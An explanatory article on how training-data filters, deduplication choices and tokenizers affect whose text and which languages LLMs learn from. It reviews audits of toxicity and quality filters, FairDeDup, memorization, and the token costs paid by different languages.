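The toxicity classifiers removed little, but two of them removed sentences about Western women three to four times as often as sentences about Western men. Part of that gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women in sentences removed by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered data. A developer might want those sentences removed. The experiment covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. It also removed single sentences, whereas C4's rule removes whole pages and so would remove more text.

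The choice of classifier matters as much as the choice to use one. The classifier used to build the Dolma dataset flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged only 36% of them. The word lists differ too. Most of the Shutterstock list's common matches were sexual terms, while Hatebase's were mainly about race. Two of Hatebase's five most frequent matches were "married to" and "of white", which suggests nobody had recently checked what the list was matching.

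### Quality filters

The last two rows of the table show much larger losses. A quality filter estimates whether a page is good enough to learn from, usually by comparing it with reference texts the developer considers good. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained theirs on 50,000 reference documents and 50,000 random web pages. Their filter discards pages that look too much like the random ones.

The choice of reference texts therefore determines what counts as good writing. OpenWebText, a common choice, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. A developer who uses it adopts the taste of Reddit's voters, probably without realizing it.

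Some filters use perplexity instead, which measures how poorly a small language model, typically one trained on Wikipedia, predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Unfamiliar grammar lowers the probabilities and raises the perplexity, so a filter that discards high-perplexity pages can remove a well-written page in an unfamiliar dialect along with real gibberish. More recent filters ask a large language model to rate pages, or train a small classifier to imitate its ratings.

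Quality filters are a poor substitute for safety filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's preprint, both quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences that word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones, while the OpenWebText version kept 55% and 69%. Both filters also removed men more often than women, the reverse of most of the toxicity results.

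Deas and colleagues tested the widest range of filters, 16 in all. One identified English, one detected toxicity, and the rest judged quality by measures such as similarity to Wikipedia or OpenWebText, perplexity, and language models' ratings of educational value. The researchers took equal numbers of web texts that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL or at least 80% likely to be WME. They put each filter's scores on a common scale and compared the two groups' averages. Thirteen filters favored WME. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference, which is surprising given how Wikipedia is written.

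This comparison has some weaknesses. A lower average score leads to more removals only if enough texts fall below the cutoff. The WME texts were about 50% longer on average, which may have affected some scores. And if the dialect classifier works as badly on these texts as it did on C4, many of the "AAL" texts were keyword lists, which a quality filter should reject.

A second test avoids the last problem by using AAL from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above both song lyrics and tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, so filters are usually applied to the kinds of AAL they score lowest. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

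Strict filtering can remove nearly all of the African American Language (AAL) in a collection. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages from FineWeb that a classifier labels educational. Only 0.0009% of its documents are in AAL, about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. RedPajama-v2, which its publishers filtered only lightly, has 0.18%, the highest share of the 12 collections Deas and colleagues examined.

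The African American Language (AAL) that gets through the filters is often unnatural. About 12% of the AAL pages in C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the readers found AAL features, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some of those came from companies imitating AAL on social media. A model trained on this material may learn a distorted version of how AAL speakers write, even if the dataset's documentation accurately lists AAL among its contents.

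### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

A guardrail is a model that checks users' requests and a chatbot's answers and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. It does much the same job as a toxicity filter, but after training, though a developer could also run one over training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters with three guardrails of about 8 billion parameters each, using sentences from the August 2024 snapshot. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention cisgender and transgender people.

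| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT (toxicity classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, as did the Shutterstock word list. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The word list flagged many of the same sentences as two modern language models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, with moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.5 with each).

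Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that, by their description, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the percentages don't measure the share of web text that the systems would remove. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples from the same snapshot, the Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the group.

Selecting only flagged sentences can create differences between groups in the list's flagging rate. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 4% of the sentences about each of two groups. The other filters flag a further 4% for the first group and 1% for the second, with no overlap. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, even though it flags the same share of all sentences about each group and the filters together remove less text about the second. The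 audit gives good reason to suspect that filters remove more text about transgender people, but it doesn't establish how much more, or even that they remove more overall.

The published figures also conflict with the description of the set. If every flagged sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Some sentences in the "flagged" set therefore probably set off none of the filters. The 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but the paper gives the combined total as 308,308.

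The audit's most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that the systems erase a marginalized group. But many of the sentences may have come from a few sex advertisements copied across many pages, which would trigger a list of sexual words but not a hate-speech classifier. The audit's examples from other places include escort advertisements. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many Central American sentences they had or describe any check for duplicates or spam. Their confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent, so 200 copies of one advertisement would count as 200 pieces of evidence. Until somebody counts the distinct sentences and websites, this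 result is weak evidence of bias against Central Americans.

For the audit, two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and judged whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged. Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about doctors scraping a wart to examine it, which an annotator wanted to keep for people with the condition.

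The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but because they kept most of them, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.46. They would have removed some advertisements for sex work as degrading and kept others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. The researchers also deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely to be harder cases than usual, so 88.5% is not an estimate for flagged text in general. It does suggest that a reasonable person would question many of the removals.

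### How small losses add up

Pipelines often apply several filters in a row, and modest differences between groups can then become large ones. Suppose each of three filters passes 90% of one group's text and 80% of another's. If the filters work independently, the shares that survive all three are

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If three filters each remove 10% of one group's documents and 20% of another's, independently of one another, about 73% of the first group's documents and 51% of the second's remain, so the gap grows from 10 points to 22. Real filters overlap to some extent. If all three removed exactly the same documents, the gap would stay at 10 points, and if they never removed the same one, 70% and 40% would remain, a gap of 30 points. Anyone who audits each filter separately will find only a 10-point gap each time and miss the combined effect.

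Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for a real model. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, published up to about the end of 2024. They found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out, from blocklists to hand-picked sources, but most developers had not released the code needed to reproduce their filtering. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports for several models, including Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The developers of those models may have filtered anyway, and newer reports may include more detail. But the survey found that openness had declined since C4's builders and auditors published their work.

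A company can check its own filters with little work. The pipeline can record how many documents enter and leave each step, broken down by dialect, topic and country, and save a random sample of what it discards. Reading 50 discarded pages takes an afternoon and would have revealed the medical pages missing from C4. The breakdown by dialect depends on the classifier's accuracy, so someone who speaks the dialect should also read some of the discarded pages.

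### What filtering gains and costs

Unfiltered web text contains a great deal of pornography, abuse and spam, so developers have good reason not to train a model on all of it. According to Stranisci and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowered their benchmark scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite the same work as finding that the filtered models were also worse at recognizing toxic text. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model for content moderation, since it has had few examples of abuse to learn from.

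There is less evidence about how filtering affects the people whose writing it removes. Dodge and colleagues argued that models trained on C4 would do worse on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it, and neither did Deas and colleagues. The two later audits did not include such a test either. A direct test would be to train two small models, one with the blocklist and one without, and compare how accurately they interpret AAL. The difference might be small, because removing the blocklist would restore little AAL.

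Adding more African American Language to training data doesn't automatically benefit its speakers. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more of it without people's consent could increase privacy risks, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. A model can learn to understand a dialect without imitating it, but it still needs training data in that dialect.

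Some developers label harmful text instead of deleting it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic content in its training data but kept it, and used the labels at a later stage. Labeling makes a bad threshold easier to fix because the text is still there.

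## Deduplication: which copy is kept

Web datasets contain many copies because newspapers reprint the same agency story, shops reuse a manufacturer's product photo, and crawlers collect the same pages again every few weeks. Deduplication removes these repeats so that a model doesn't spend training time on the same material again. Before the software can run, somebody has to decide how alike two items must be to count as copies, and which member of a group of copies stays in the dataset. Which copy is kept matters because the copies often aren't interchangeable.

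### What counts as a copy

Exact matching finds passages that repeat word for word. *GneissWeb* (2025), which adds this step to FineWeb, keeps the first occurrence of a repeated passage and deletes later matches of more than 50 tokens. Which occurrence counts as first depends on the order in which the software reads the files. If it reads a reprint before the original article, it keeps the shared text in the reprint and deletes it from the original.

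Small edits can defeat exact matching, so many pipelines also use MinHash, which finds near-duplicates. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and defines the similarity of two documents, s, as the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the software uses a hash function to turn each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. It then keeps only the smallest number from each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature.

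Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used five-word runs and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that FineWeb's software matches two documents is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.8, so many borderline matches depend on chance. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) used 20 buckets of 13 hashes, which lowers the chance at 0.75 to 38%, although it compares runs of 24 characters, so the two similarity scales differ somewhat. FineWeb's software also chains matches, so if documents A and B both match C, all three join one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. It then keeps one document per cluster at random.

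Semantic deduplication compares items by meaning. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each item, with similar lists for items with similar content. The SemDeDup method, introduced at Meta by Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), embeds every item, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and treats two items in a cluster as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item farthest from the cluster's center. In a set of 440 million captioned web images, one cluster had about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag.

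Abbas and colleagues set the similarity threshold by hand to get a dataset of the size they wanted, so the target size determined which images counted as duplicates. Removing half the images required a threshold of about 0.88, where 1 means identical. As the threshold falls, the duplicates increasingly include different photographs of similar scenes, so pictures of two different doctors in white coats could count as duplicates. The method also ignores captions, so it keeps only one description of a picture that appears with ten different ones.

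The rule for choosing which copy to keep varies. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) keeps the video with the highest resolution, while *IronViT* (2026) prioritizes images far from the center. NVIDIA's documentation for its semantic deduplication tool summarizes the last step as "keeping one representative per group".

### Removing copies changes the mix

If a model trains on every page once, a text with nine copies gets nine times the weight of a text with one. Suppose a collection holds 100 articles from a news agency, each on nine websites, and 100 blog posts that nobody copied. The agency supplies 900 of the 1,000 pages, or 90%. After deduplication, it supplies 50%. Whether this is an improvement depends on why people copied the articles, and the software has no information about that.

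Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, expecting this to raise benchmark scores. They started with the newest crawl and worked backward, deleting from each older crawl anything that matched text in a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of the remaining text did little better than one trained without deduplication.

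To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens of a 2013 crawl that had survived deduplication, and another on 171 billion tokens of the deleted text, after removing the duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text had more ads, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. This is probably because good pages tend to stay online, so newer crawls contain them too and the procedure deletes the old copies. Junk that soon disappeared from the web has no later copy, so it stays. The good pages are still in the full dataset, but each now counts only once, the same as a piece of junk.

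Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and matched the scores of RefinedWeb, a strong rival dataset. Lighter ways of removing duplicates across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address, all lowered scores. FineWeb therefore lets a page that stayed online throughout appear up to 96 times, which favors publishers who can keep a website running for a decade. The tests used 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. Penedo and colleagues found in a simulation that a small sample contains far fewer repeats than the full dataset, so their result may not hold for a model trained on all of it.

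*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, removes duplicates across all crawls but records how many copies each document had, so the decision can be reversed. Deduplication helped in general, though the benefit varied between languages and had no clear relation to how much text each had. *FineWeb2* then used the counts to repeat some documents up to ten times. In French, the quality filters had rejected an unusually large share of documents that appeared only once and of those with the most copies, so both groups were repeated little or not at all. Repeating documents this way generally raised scores, but it also lets the quality filters, with their dialect problems, influence the weights.

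### Memorization and privacy

Repetition also makes a model more likely to reproduce its training data word for word, including personal details. According to earlier work reviewed in *Merlin* (2026), removing repeated passages cut such memorization about tenfold, and memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), retraining models on deduplicated text significantly reduced the risk of privacy attacks. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) attributes most memorization in fine-tuning to duplicates.

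Under FineWeb's approach, a personal web page that stays up for ten years can enter the training data dozens of times, a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure. The FineWeb pipeline masks email addresses and public IP addresses, which protects only some of the personal information such a page might contain.

Near-copies cause memorization too. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted made-up 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a language model on them. They tested how well they could tell those passages from similar ones the model had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. Changing four tokens in each repeat lowered the score only to 0.87, and changing 32 lowered it to 0.68. Four well-spaced changes are enough to get past a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens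 in a row. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that copies with a tenth of their text changed keep 60–80% of the effect of exact copies.

Repeated fragments of a string can be enough for a model to memorize it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that models had memorized even though the data contained no exact duplicates of them. After the researchers deleted other text containing the names in those addresses, the retrained models reproduced only 10 of the addresses.

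A looser definition of "copy" would catch more of these cases, but it would also delete more text that only resembles other text. *CuraWeb* (2026) criticizes fixed similarity thresholds such as 0.95 for this reason. It replaces them with a weighted vote and reports that this preserves many useful technical documents.

### FairDeDup: choosing the survivor

The choice of survivor had a large test in 2024, when Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, ran what they believe was the first large-scale experiment on pruning and fairness. They trained three versions of CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space so that a photo of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". One version used everything still available from LAION-400M, about 375 million captioned web images. Another used the half that SemDeDup kept. The third used a half chosen by their own method,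 FairDeDup, which changes only the survival rule:

1. A person lists the concepts to protect. Slyman and colleagues listed 110, such as "old black woman" and "young latino man". The software puts each concept into three captions and averages their embeddings.
2. It embeds and clusters the images as SemDeDup does.
3. Within a cluster, it picks an image that it hasn't yet processed and gathers all the images similar enough to count as duplicates of it.
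4. It calculates how similar the images kept so far in that cluster are to each concept, on average, and finds the concept with the lowest average.
5. From the gathered group, it keeps the image most similar to that concept and discards the rest. It then updates the averages and returns to step 3 until no images remain.

For the first group in each cluster, no averages exist yet, so the software keeps the image with the highest average similarity to all 110 concepts. If "old woman" has the lowest average in a cluster of doctors, the software next keeps the duplicate with the highest CLIP similarity to "old woman".

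On six standard measures, the SemDeDup model scored at most 0.4 points lower than the full-data model, and the FairDeDup model at most 0.8 points lower. To test fairness, the researchers had each model sort pictures of people into 52 categories, mostly occupations, and compared true positive rates between groups. The table gives the average gap across categories and the gap in the worst category, both in percentage points.

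| Groups compared | Gap | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine presentation | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| | Worst | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| | Worst | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| | Worst | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
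| | Worst | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps, had mixed effects by skin tone and slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every row except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

An image search test gave similar results. The researchers searched a set of face photos with 240 captions such as "a photo of a smart person" and compared the top 1,000 results with the whole set. With the full-data model, the over-represented gender's share of the top results was typically about 13% higher than its share of the whole set. The excess was 17% after SemDeDup and 13% after FairDeDup. FairDeDup also reduced the imbalance between racial groups, but the most over-represented age group's excess was 34%, compared with 27% for the full-data model and 25% after SemDeDup.

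Accuracy, by contrast, barely depended on which copy was kept. On a standard image test, it was 66.90% when Abbas and colleagues kept either the item farthest from the center or a random item, and 66.73% when they kept the nearest. On Slyman and colleagues' six measures, SemDeDup and FairDeDup never differed by more than 0.6 points, but their worst gender gaps differed by 4.8 points. A developer who compares rules for choosing a copy only by benchmark score would conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

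The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Slyman and colleagues report only one training run for each dataset, and the two pruned models differed by seven or eight points in either direction on some narrower benchmarks, so chance may explain part of the fairness differences too. Categories were counted if they had as few as 25 people from each group, which makes the worst-category figures especially uncertain. Both pruned models were also trained for about half as many steps as the full-data model, which could have widened the gender gap. A fourth model, trained on data where the copy to keep was chosen at random, would have shown whether the harm came from SemDeDup's selection rule or from deduplication in general.

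A smaller experiment gives firmer evidence that the rule changes who remains in the data. Slyman and colleagues deduplicated a set of labeled photographs ten times with different random seeds. The share showing people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. Skin tone and age followed the same pattern, and the differences between the methods were too consistent to be chance. An image can be far from the center because of an odd crop or background, regardless of who is in it, so a rule that keeps the least typical images does not necessarily favor minorities.

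### Somebody still has to name the groups

FairDeDup protects only the groups on its list. Slyman and colleagues started with groups that the law commonly protects and kept those that existing fairness datasets label. They left out religion because the datasets had no labels for it, and the tests couldn't measure bias related to disability either. Gaps in labeling therefore limited both which groups the method protected and which biases the tests could measure.

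The method also depends on which images CLIP matches to a phrase like "latino man", which may have little to do with how the person in the photograph identifies. Some phrases may get low similarity scores with every image, and the software would then keep favoring them even when the groups they describe are well represented. Because the software handles each cluster separately, it can't balance male and female dancers who are in different clusters. Slyman and colleagues accepted this limit partly to stop the software from making up for missing female doctors by keeping extra female nurses.

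*VL-Dedup* (2026) lists FairDeDup among the methods it builds on or compares with, but newer work doesn't always check representation. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) removed 15% of a set of 5.2 million face photographs, keeping the largest file in each group of duplicates. Accuracy rose from 97.20% to 97.27%, while removing the same number of images at random from each person gave 97.18%. They reported no results by demographic group, so their study can't show whether every group benefited. *Mapping the Concept Landscape* (2026) warns that when software prunes by embeddings, people can't tell which concepts it is discarding, and proposes pruning by named concepts instead.

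A team can check this before training a model. On Slyman and colleagues' data, embedding and clustering, which both methods share, took most of the time. Choosing which copies to keep took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors. The team can therefore try several selection rules on the same clusters and compare who and what remains under each.

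## Tokenizers: how text is split and what that costs each language

A language model works on numbers, so its tokenizer gives every token an ID. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts, and replacing it later means retraining at least part of the model. Many teams inherit a default tokenizer when they download somebody else's code or model. For each language, that tokenizer affects what people pay, how much text the model can take in at once and, less predictably, how well the model works.

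### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a close relative. BPE builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighboring tokens. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the text "she_shakes_shoes", where underscores stand for spaces:

1. At the start, every character is a token, which makes 16 tokens.
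2. The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, more than any other, so the software adds "sh" to the vocabulary and merges each occurrence. That leaves 13 tokens.
3. Two pairs now occur twice: "_" with "sh", and "e" with "s". The software breaks the tie by merging the first, which leaves 11 tokens.
4. It then merges "e" and "s", which leaves nine: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es.

No pair now occurs more than once, so the process stops. On a real collection of text, it continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often more than 100,000 tokens.

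To tokenize new text, the software applies the same merges in the same order. With this tiny vocabulary, "_shoes" takes three tokens for six characters. "_oaks" takes five tokens for five characters, because none of its pairs was common in the training text. Likewise, if most of the tokenizer's training text is English, common English words become single tokens while words in other languages stay split into several tokens.

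Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, which lets them encode any text. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi or Amharic letter takes three. Hindi or Amharic text can therefore need up to three tokens per letter if the tokenizer has learned few merges for its script.

BPE leaves several other choices open. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, studied 14 popular tokenizers that differ in all of these ways:

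| Choice | Range among the 14 tokenizers | Example of a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English only to more than 100 languages | Words missing from the text end up in pieces |
| Vocabulary size | 259 to about 256,000 | A larger vocabulary shortens texts but makes the model bigger |
| Normalization | Keep characters as typed, or convert variants to a standard form | "²" can turn into "2" |
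| Splitting rules | Where one token has to end | Most rules stop "New York" from becoming one token |
| Digits | One per token, groups of three, or whatever the merges produce | "1337" can become "133" and "7" |
| Spaces | Keep them all, or collapse several into one | Collapsing them destroys the indentation in code |

Vocabularies also contain special tokens that mark things like the start of a chat message, which the section on chat templates covers.

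### Paying by the token

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, and they also measure a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) in tokens. The tokenization premium of a language is

premium = tokens needed in that language / tokens needed for the same content in English

Suppose a customer's message takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in another language, a premium of 3. At $2 per million tokens, processing a million such messages costs $2,000 in English and $6,000 in the other language. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds 128 of the messages in English but only 42 in the other language.

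Long conversations can widen the gap further. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated a conversation in which each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English, or 1.41 times as many for the same content in French, and the software resends the whole history every turn. It used Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which doubles from $2 to $4 per million tokens when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. The French conversation passes that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. By turn 40, the English conversation has cost about $8.20 and the French one about $17.40, which is 112% more for 41% more tokens. The percentage gap shrinks after that, and discounts for text that the provider has already processed would reduce both bills.

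Researchers documented these costs in 2023. As Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, recounts, Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues, comparing 22 languages, showed that speakers of the languages with high token counts paid more and ran out of context sooner. Newer tokenizers have reduced many of these gaps. Churchill and Skiena measured premiums for three generations of OpenAI's tokenizers on translations of the same sentences:

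| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

OpenAI also uses the GPT-4o tokenizer for the GPT-5 family, so the last column is still relevant. Other companies' tokenizers can differ widely. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two downloadable model families. If a student runs one of these models offline to avoid OpenAI's charges, their computer has to process nearly three times as many tokens for the same Bengali text.

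In September 2026, Serval compared seven tokenizers from widely used models. French premiums ranged from 1.31 to 1.58, and each tokenizer's median premium across 124 translations was between 1.69 and 2.15. The tokenizer from Mistral, a French company, had the lowest premium for French and the highest for Khmer, at 14.32, compared with 2.43 for Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer. Part of the French premium comes from the length of the translations, which had 18% more characters than the English originals.

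A low premium doesn't guarantee a low price, either. Claude's current tokenizer has a middling French premium of 1.45, but it split the English text into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others. The price of a whole document is therefore a better basis for comparing providers.

### Checking a premium

Câmara, Serval and Somide all work for AI companies, but anyone can repeat a token count. Their choices of formula and test text matter more than who employs them.

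Somide measured 20 African languages and reported premiums on GPT-5's tokenizer of 7.4 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. These figures compare tokens per word, which overstates the premium for languages that express the same content in fewer words. For example, if an English sentence has 20 words and 25 tokens and its translation has 16 words and 150 tokens, the translation uses 6 times as many tokens but 7.5 times as many tokens per word. This probably explains why Churchill and Skiena got only 5.91 for Amharic with the same tokenizer.

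Normalization can also change the result. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports a premium of 3.56 for Vietnamese with GPT-4o's tokenizer on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, more than double the 1.50 in the table above. A computer can store an accented Vietnamese letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accent marks, and Câmara's file probably used separate marks. Qwen's tokenizer, which combines the letter and its marks before splitting the text, had a premium of only 1.47 on the same file. If this explanation is right, two Vietnamese users could type sentences that look identical and pay quite different amounts for them.

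A very low premium can be misleading, because some tokenizers replace anything they can't encode with a single "unknown" token, which lowers the token count by discarding text. Câmara excluded results affected by this problem, including those for a Brazilian tokenizer that replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese with the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model. The tokenizer probably turned most of the Chinese into unknown tokens. Churchill and Skiena suggest that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but they counted only ten three-byte characters in it, and nearly all common Chinese characters take three bytes.

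High token counts tend to go with worse answers as well as higher prices. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for 10 models in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower when words took more tokens, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the analyses. These languages also tend to have little training data, which could cause both the high token counts and the low accuracy, so controlled experiments are more informative.

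### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, the same mix of training data in five languages and the same starting weights wherever their vocabularies overlapped. Only the tokenizers differed. The researchers then wrote easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, and had native speakers alter them in realistic ways with typos, missing accents, text typed on a foreign keyboard or unusual Unicode characters. They measured robustness by the relative drop in accuracy:

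drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

Drops are measured relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 0.25. The average drop was 0.24, and individual models ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. Typos and similar noise caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Leaving out the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") led Llama 3.2's tokenizer to split it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which bear little relation to the original words.

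The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of just 32,000 tokens learned only from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that the model is robust because TokenMonster represents the same word in fewer ways. Many tokenizers, for example, have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. But the TokenMonster model also did worse on the original questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

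Decorative Unicode characters caused the largest average drop, 0.53. The tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, had a drop of only 0.11 because it converts such characters to ordinary ones. But this means the model can't reproduce the original characters, which would be a problem for anyone who needs exact text.

A larger model didn't help much. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion. But because the 14 tokenizers differ in many ways at once, the experiment can't show which choice caused which result.

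### Changing one choice at a time

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters and compared 25 pairs whose tokenizers differed in one choice. Their main measure was bits per byte, the model's total prediction error on a text divided by the text's length in bytes, where lower is better. In 18 of the 25 pairs, average bits per byte across 31 languages differed between the two models by more than different random seeds would explain.

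Training the tokenizer on English alone did the most harm, even though the model still trained on all 31 languages. It raised the average by 0.0386 bits per byte, about 33 times the standard deviation between seeds. Training the tokenizer on only the six languages with the most data raised the average by 0.0202. But on text with the same mix of languages as the training data, the score rose by 0.00025, which is within the noise. Most of that text is English, Russian, mathematics or code. A developer who watched only this aggregate score would conclude that dropping 25 languages from the tokenizer's training did no harm.

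The researchers also found a bug in several of their own tokenizers. Unless the BPE software is configured to start with all 256 possible bytes, it includes only the ones that appear in its training text. Some tokenizers trained on English text lacked 32 of the 128 byte values tested. Most were obscure control characters, but one was the left brace, "{", which many programming languages need. Rebuilding one of these tokenizers correctly made its average score slightly worse, by 0.009 bits per byte, so checking the score would not have exposed the bug.

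These comparisons don't hold the amount of training text constant. Each model trained on about 9.2 billion tokens, but the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another averages two, the first model trains on 36.8 billion bytes and the second on half as much. When Meister and colleagues left a language out of the tokenizer's training, the model typically trained on 18% less text in that language, so some of the harm may come from having less training text. They retrained selected pairs on equal amounts of text, and one of the 25 comparisons reversed.

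TokSuite has the same problem on a larger scale. Its 100 billion tokens amounted to about 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the unequal amounts had not caused the differences in robustness. Equal token budgets are still a reasonable test for a developer with fixed computing power, since fitting more text into each token is a practical advantage.

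### What bits per byte measures

Researchers often use bits per byte because they believe it allows a fair comparison between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it doesn't, using models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability, so its score is

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

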